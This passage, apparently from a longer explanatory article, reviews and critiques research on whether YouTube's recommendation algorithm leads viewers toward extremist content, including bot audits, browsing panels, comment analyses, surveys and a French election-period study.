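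Some commentators paid more attention to the first half of that argument. In *YouTube Algorithms Don't Turn Unsuspecting Masses Into Extremists, New Study Suggests*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Wolfe (2022) called the rabbit hole concern "overblown" and accused tech critics and politicians of fearmongering. Wolfe cited 108 cases in which recommendations led people from innocuous videos toward extremist content, but 97 of those led to alternative channels and only 11 to extremist ones. The preprint's evidence against the rabbit hole concern was therefore stronger than Wolfe's summary of it. But Nyhan told Wolfe that YouTube should not "escape scrutiny for providing free hosting, subscriptions, etc."

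Others took up the hosting argument. The New York Times' *The YouTube Rabbit Hole Is Nuanced* advised policymakers to worry less about unwitting viewers and more about how YouTube might harden the views of people already inclined to extremism. Nyhan told the Times that social media "facilitates demand meeting supply of extreme viewpoints". Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* (2023) noted that YouTube's algorithms had improved but that experts warned radicalizing videos still do harm.

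Tiffany (2023) reported the findings in *Very, Very Few People Are Falling Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, an article for *The Atlantic*. According to its subheading, YouTube's crackdown "seems to have worked", but the world would never know what had happened before. The researchers had no data from before the 2019 changes, so they could not tell whether those changes had reduced anything. They wrote only that the changes were a possible reason for the lack of rabbit holes.

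The article also contained a weaker inference, which Nieman Lab's *The world will never get the truth about YouTube's rabbit holes* repeated. It said that most viewers of extremist videos subscribed to an extremist channel, "meaning that they hadn't been pushed there by the algorithm". A subscription shows that someone chose to follow a channel, but not how they first found it. For example, a viewer could have subscribed in 2017 on the same day that YouTube recommended the channel.

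Chen and colleagues raised the possibility that recommendations had drawn people to these channels, and increased their resentment, before the 2018 survey measured it. By 2020 the people most likely to follow such recommendations might already have subscribed, leaving few new cases to find. The authors also called their rabbit hole figures lower bounds, partly because the extension did not cover phones and some browsers. Even 1.0% of roughly 250 million American adults would be 2.5 million people, although the paper's margin of error allows for anything from under one million to more than four million.

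The case for YouTube as a host is incomplete because the paper shows that a committed audience used the site, but not what that audience would do if YouTube removed the channels. Some viewers might follow the channels to another site, while others might lose interest. Amplification among existing viewers also remains uncertain.

### Videos embedded on other sites

The 2023 paper counted only videos that people opened on YouTube. One of its authors, Christo Wilson, also worked on *U.S. Users’ Exposure to YouTube Videos On- and Off-platform* (2024), a study of YouTube videos embedded in other websites. That study covered 1,133 Americans from the same three kinds of group over six months and recorded every playable YouTube video on the pages they visited.

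Participants came across more YouTube videos on other sites than on YouTube itself. Right-leaning websites embedded more videos from alternative and extremist channels than centrist or left-leaning sites did. People who encountered those channels on other sites were significantly more likely to later watch them on YouTube.

Northeastern University's *Extremist communities continue to rely on YouTube for hosting* presents this as evidence that the "rabbit-holing" begins on other sites. The study supports a connection between the two kinds of exposure, but someone who reads far-right websites may seek out far-right videos anyway. The university's headline also says that most videos "are viewed off-site", but the study counted videos that appeared on a page, whether or not anyone played them.

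Wilson told the university that YouTube was "aiding and abetting these fringe communities" and should moderate its channels more strictly. Because YouTube can see where people embed its videos, Wilson suggested that it look closely at channels that appear on known misinformation sites. That could help YouTube find channels to review, but misinformation sites can also embed accurate videos, so YouTube would still have to judge what each channel had posted.

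## Other evidence on whether YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers

Chen and colleagues had no data from before YouTube's 2019 changes and no comparison group that browsed without recommendations. Other teams have tried to fill those gaps, and a few have studied whether viewing is correlated with changes in people's opinions.

### YouTube before the 2019 changes

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) made the most direct before-and-after comparison in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the first 20 recommendations from the newest video on each of more than 1,000 news and information channels. They trained software to estimate, from a video's title, transcript and comments, whether it promoted a conspiracy theory.

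By this estimate, conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018. YouTube announced its changes in January 2019, and the share began a steady decline in April, briefly reaching 3% in early June. By a second estimate, which gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, the share rose again after May and ended only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

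YouTube probably recommended more conspiracy videos before the spring of 2019. But conspiracy videos are not necessarily extremist, and many of these were about ancient aliens or biblical prophecy. QAnon and similar political theories accounted for 12.6% of the conspiracy recommendations.

The main evidence that people moved toward extremism in those years comes from comments. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues analyzed more than 72 million comments on 349 channels. They treated "alt-right" channels, which promote white supremacist ideas, as the extreme, and "alt-lite" and "Intellectual Dark Web" channels as possible gateways to it. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had commented only on the two milder types in an earlier year. People who had first commented only on mainstream media channels never made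 up more than 6% of alt-right commenters.

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, objected that few viewers comment. Jordan Peterson's most popular video, for example, had 4.7 million views and about ten thousand comments. They also pointed out that a commenter may disagree with the video, although Ribeiro's team had checked 900 comments and found only five critical ones. The bigger problem is that comments don't show what led people to the videos.

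Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a viewer who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations in a row, chosen at random but favoring the more frequent ones. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this viewer came across an alt-right channel about 1 time in 25 when following YouTube's recommended channels and about 1 time in 2,000 when following recommended videos. Even the lower figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations for channels the team had not collected, which made up more than three quarters of the total.

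The researchers gathered these recommendations between May and July 2019, after YouTube had begun changing its recommendation system. The low figure therefore doesn't measure what YouTube recommended during the years when the commenters were moving to more extreme channels.

Ledwich and Zaitsev's own study has the same limitation. They classified 816 political channels and estimated how recommendations directed traffic among them, using mostly data from 2019. Mainstream outlets, including Fox News, gained the most traffic, while conspiracy and "white identitarian" channels received almost none. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist videos.

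Ledwich and Zaitsev collected the recommendations with an anonymous account that had watched nothing. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered this a fatal flaw because the worry was about recommendations that adapt to the viewer. Ledwich and Zaitsev thought YouTube was unlikely to treat anonymous viewers very differently, but they also said they had noticed recommendations becoming more specific with each video watched.

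*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the best record of actual viewing, a Nielsen panel that tracked the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right channels' share of YouTube watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, although the number of people who mainly watched them fell slightly after late 2016. The share for "anti-woke" channels, a category that overlaps heavily with the ADL study's alternative channels, grew from 0.31% to 1.02%.

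The researchers looked at which page each person had visited just before a video:

| Type of channel | Another YouTube video | YouTube homepage | Search | Outside page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far right | 35.8% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 41.3% |
| Anti-woke | 38.6% | 12.0% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Right | 37.7% | 7.2% | 9.1% | 40.2% |
| Center | 32.0% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| Left | 40.1% | 10.7% | 10.5% | 33.7% |

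(The remaining views came from channel pages and other parts of YouTube.)

Hosseinmardi and colleagues emphasized that most far-right views did not follow another video. But YouTube's homepage also consists largely of recommendations, and including views from it raises the share of far-right views that YouTube's software might have prompted to about 44%. That is below the 51% for left-wing channels and close to the 41% for centrist ones, so far-right channels do not appear to have depended unusually heavily on recommendations. If people had several tabs open, the share of views attributed to sources outside YouTube would be too high.

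Far-right videos were also no more common late in a viewing session than early in it. This is evidence against a rabbit hole effect within a single session, but not much evidence either way about gradual change over months.

In the panel, about 2% of people in the anti-woke audience moved to the far-right audience in an average month, while 6% of the far-right audience moved the other way. The panel and the comment data can both be right, despite seeming to contradict each other, because a small share of a large audience can supply many of the members of a much smaller one.

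None of these teams recorded what YouTube recommended to real viewers of extremist channels before 2019. It is therefore unknown whether the site was once much more effective at recruiting viewers for those channels, and that probably won't change unless YouTube releases its own records.

### What recommendations add to viewers' own preferences

To isolate the effect of YouTube's recommendations from viewers' choices, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) created 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds apiece, then followed YouTube's "Up Next" recommendations for up to 20 videos.

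The political slant of the videos barely changed along the way. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts. But the share of recommendations for "problematic" channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and about 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

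That second result sounds worse than it is, because the list of 4,150 problematic channels was broad enough to include "religious conservative" and "socialist" channels as well as white supremacist and QAnon ones. Even accounts trained on centrist videos received 16,101 recommendations for these channels, compared with 22,146 for very-right accounts.

The team also softened its conclusions between preprint and publication. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer*, the 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". In the published paper, the team wrote that it did not find "meaningful increases in ideological extremity". People who cite this research as proof of radicalization are often relying on a claim that the team later dropped.

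Automated accounts have artificial histories, so Brown and colleagues used real people. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes their experiment, in which 527 YouTube users installed a browser extension in the fall of 2020. Each participant was assigned a starting video and a rule, such as always clicking the third recommendation, and followed the rule for 20 steps. YouTube could personalize its recommendations as usual, but participants' preferences could not affect which ones they clicked.

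Liberals and conservatives received slightly different recommendations that overlapped a great deal. Fourteen people, or about 3%, ended up in what the researchers called a rabbit hole, where the recommendations were narrow and further left or right than 95% of all recommendations in the study. This definition concerns political slant, so a participant could meet it without seeing a white supremacist video.

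Both experiments suggested a modest pull to the right. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 automated accounts, reached the opposite conclusion. The teams built their accounts and measured ideology differently. Since nobody has shown which difference explains the disagreement, it would be unwise to rely heavily on either claim.

Automated accounts also imitate viewers poorly because they click on whatever comes next. Chandio and Nithyanand (2025), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, describe a resulting conflict in the evidence: audits suggest that recommendation systems promote extreme videos, but records of real viewing show that people rarely watch them unless they already like such material. Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West named this the "amplification paradox" in 2023.

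The ADL study's figures show how this can happen. When people watching unlisted channels followed a recommendation, they seldom chose an alternative channel. An account that clicked at random would have chosen one nearly four times as often. It would then have landed on a page with many more recommendations for alternative channels, so the difference between the account and real viewers would grow with each click.

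For people already watching extremist channels, an account clicking at random would instead underestimate how much extremist content they watch, because they favored recommendations for more of it. The paradox is therefore good evidence against the idea that YouTube radicalizes ordinary viewers in large numbers, but it is less reassuring about committed ones.

*Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that only YouTube promoted extreme material after an account had interacted with far-right content. *Systematic review*, a survey of earlier research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, concluded that the system "can facilitate pathways" to such content, which could be true even if few people follow them.

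In 2024, Hosseinmardi and another group of colleagues tried to measure the recommendation system's effect more directly, using "counterfactual bots". Some bots copied the viewing of real people. Others started from the same histories but then followed recommendations according to fixed rules, and the researchers compared what the two groups watched. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, summarize the result as a moderating effect, with individual preferences explaining most of the variation in partisan viewing.

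This is probably the best evidence that viewers' choices matter more than the algorithm. Still, it compares people with bots that have no preferences, so it doesn't show what people would watch if YouTube made no recommendations. The people in the study received recommendations throughout, and earlier ones may have helped form their tastes. Recommendations could also moderate viewing on average and still lead a few people to more extreme videos than they would have found alone.

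### Whether watching changes people's views

Most of this research treats viewing as a stand-in for radicalization, but someone can watch an extreme video without being persuaded by it. To test whether recommendations change viewers' opinions, researchers need to vary the recommendations and then measure those opinions.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed participants real YouTube videos with altered recommendations. In the main design, participants started with one video, which they could watch or skip, and then chose the next from four options. For some participants, three of the four options shared the political perspective of the video they had just watched. For others, the options were evenly split. Participants could watch up to five videos in a session.

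The slanted recommendations had limited effects on political attitudes. Because the researchers controlled the recommendations, this is stronger evidence about cause and effect than any study of browsing records. But the two conditions were fairly similar, since one offered three like-minded options out of four and the other offered two. Five videos are also very few compared with the many hours a week that the heaviest viewers in the 2023 paper spent on YouTube. The experiment makes it less likely that a short run of one-sided recommendations polarizes people, but it cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years, or one on the small number of people most drawn to extremist channels.

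Browsing records cover longer periods but leave the cause uncertain. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people who had watched at least four far-right videos in one session later increased their daily far-right viewing by about 31 seconds more than similar people who had not. The researchers warned against treating this difference as an effect of the videos, because people whose interest is already growing may watch several in a row. The comparison also did not measure changes in belief.

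Chandio and Nithyanand surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again in August 2022, and combined the answers with data on their YouTube viewing during the year between. Participants answered questions about two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. The researchers asked whether they would support a group that broke the law or used violence on behalf of their own views. This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of radicalization than most in the field.

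The researchers labeled people "more extreme" if their scores had risen unusually far. After excluding people who had watched fewer than 50 videos, they compared 52 people in that category with 286 whose views had stayed roughly stable. The language in the videos the first group watched scored 6.8% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance.

Angry videos may have made these people more willing to support violence. It is just as possible that people who were becoming angrier looked for angrier videos, or that something else in their lives caused both changes. The timing does not show which explanation is right. Exposure to anger and grievance fell over the year in the group that became more extreme, while exposure to anger rose among people whose views were stable.

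Some of the apparent change in views may also be noise. The researchers scored each person by whichever of the two issues had shifted more, which produced an average rise of 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. The average rises on the individual issues were between 0.06 and 0.13 points. Picking the larger of two changes will make people look more radical even if their answers only vary randomly from one year to the next, so some of the 52 may have crossed the threshold by chance.

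The paper also compared channels' content. Channels that the "more extreme" group watched more than expected scored 39.8% higher for anger than those it watched less than expected. But 70% of the first set were news channels, including CNN, MSNBC, Fox and Ben Shapiro's show, compared with 34% of the second, which included *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. Much of the gap in anger could be the difference between political news and light entertainment.

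Chandio and Nithyanand then tested whether changes in one series helped predict later changes in another. For the "more extreme" group, anger in new videos helped predict anger in what people watched a few days later, and vice versa. They acknowledge that the test does not establish causation. They also had no record of which videos YouTube had recommended, so even a proven effect of viewing would not show that the algorithm was responsible.

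### Newer evidence and other countries

Nearly all of this research concerns Americans, and much of it predates 2021. For comparison, Figeac and colleagues studied YouTube's "National News" section in France during the 2022 presidential campaign, running more than 12,000 automated sessions between 17 January and 10 April. Each session began with no viewing history, opened a random news video and let autoplay choose the next four.

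Recommendations for established news outlets fell by 28.6% between the first and fifth steps, while those for creators native to YouTube rose by 27.5%. The researchers counted 444,116 recommendations for far-left politicians and 150,927 for far-right ones, but fewer than 1,500 for those on the moderate left, center and moderate right combined.

These counts are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers include politicians among YouTube-native creators, who received between 51,000 and 65,000 recommendations at the first and last steps. At that rate, the whole category would total about 300,000 over five steps, well below the count for the far left alone. The imbalance may be real, since it appears from the first step onward, but its size is doubtful.

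The reason for it is also unclear. Politicians such as the far-left leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon may have posted more videos, or attracted more viewers, than their moderate rivals. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether YouTube reflected the supply of videos or amplified part of it. Their bots also had no political views to change, so the study is about political visibility, not radicalization.

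The French study still shows a gap in the American research. About three quarters of the recommendations for politicians in the French data went to the far left. A French version of the ADL study, with similarly right-leaning channel lists, would have missed most of what the French researchers considered extreme.

Figeac and colleagues also argue that regulators should look at what YouTube shows new viewers as well as how it responds to existing ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their recommendation systems pose to public debate. A test that covers only personalization could miss an imbalance that is there from the start.

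The lack of data on phone viewing is a larger gap in the evidence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that about 40% of people in a mobile panel visited YouTube at least once a month, compared with 20% of people in a desktop panel, but they could not see which videos the mobile users watched. Audits have mostly tested the homepage, the sidebar and autoplay. They provide little evidence about Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, where viewers swipe from one clip to the next instead of choosing from a list. The amplification paradox depends on people passing over recommendations that do not interest them. Shorts viewers see at least the start of a clip before they can reject it, so findings about the sidebar may not apply to Shorts.
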